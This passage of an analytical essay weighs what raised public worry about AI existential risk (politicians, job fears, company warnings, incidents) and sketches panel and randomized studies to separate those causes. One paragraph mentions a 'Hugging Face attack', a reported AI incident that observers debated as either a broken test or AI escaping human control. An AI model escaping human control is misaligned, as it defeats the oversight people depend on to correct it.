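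The largest omission from a calculation based on readers is probably the influence of political leaders. According to Zvi, Representative Greg Casar began taking existential risk seriously as a direct result of the book by Soares and his co-author. His bill with Sanders then introduced the subject to people who had never heard of the book, yet the calculation would have counted him as one person in 267 million. Counting readers would also understate the influence of most of the bodies described so far. AISI's letter to Andy Burnham, for example, had very few readers, but they included the prime minister.

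### Other reasons to worry

In November 2023, when the UK and US set up their AI safety institutes, 43% of Americans were already concerned that AI would end the human race, so the institutes can't have caused that concern. Fiction, the arrival of ChatGPT and the open letters of that spring may have contributed. A general unease about machines probably contributed too, since 41% of Americans said in a separate YouGov survey that they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, in answer to a question that didn't mention AI.

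Jobs are another source of concern. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults, who are entering the job market. People who are angry with AI companies about jobs may be more willing to believe that the companies are also endangering humanity. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns, behind jobs and human relationships. This finding is more credible because it is inconvenient for the group.

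The effect of the companies' own statements is hard to separate from that of the campaign groups' warnings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and ControlAI were all telling the public that AI was moving dangerously fast, though they wanted different responses. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people may still believe those leaders when they admit that their own products are dangerous.

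Real incidents are perhaps the strongest rival explanation. Kobe Yank-Jacobs said in a conversation published by The Argument that he worried it would take a crisis to make AI salient, and the Hugging Face attack might have alarmed people even if no institute or campaign group had existed. But an incident and the institutions that interpret it aren't fully separate causes. Most people could not tell from the bare facts whether the attack showed a broken test or AI escaping human control. METR investigated it and the UN panel used it to warn about loss of control, so both influenced how the public understood it.

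### A study that could separate the causes

A good study would repeatedly interview a panel of people chosen at random from the whole population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) already runs such a panel and asks it about AI. Between 16 June and 19 July it interviewed 1,320 adults, including 1,241 (93%) of the 1,330 it had interviewed in February and March. Another round with the same people would show which of them became more worried after the September warnings, though not why.

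To find out why, researchers could randomly divide a larger panel into five groups. One would read an article on an unrelated subject, and another a plain account of an AI incident with no expert comment. The other three would read the same account followed by a warning from a government institute, a company executive or a campaign group, with one source per group. The researchers would arrange for each source to issue an identical warning in its own name. If the plain account changed beliefs as much as the versions with warnings, the incident itself would be the cause. If only the government institute's version changed them further, the institute's authority would matter. The researchers would ask separate questions about when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it is, whether to slow its development, and voting.

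A study comparing five groups would need about 1,570 people in each, or 7,850 in all, to detect a five-point difference between any two groups with 80% reliability. If researchers interviewed participants again after a week, a month and six months, and kept 93% of them each time, they would need to start with about 9,800. Annenberg's panel had 1,320 people, less than a seventh of that number. A five-group study of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

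Reading one article in a survey is a poor substitute for following months of news, so the researchers would also need dated records of what newspapers, broadcasters and popular accounts published each day. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack appeared weeks after the attack became public. Daily interviews that summer could have shown whether concern rose after the first news of the attack, after METR's report, or at neither point.

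Campaigners could test their own influence too. ControlAI or Build American AI could choose half of America's local media markets at random, advertise only there, and compare opinion in the two halves a month later. Some people in the other half would still hear the message through conversation or national news, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. The groups already pay for advertising, so the main extra cost would be the interviews.
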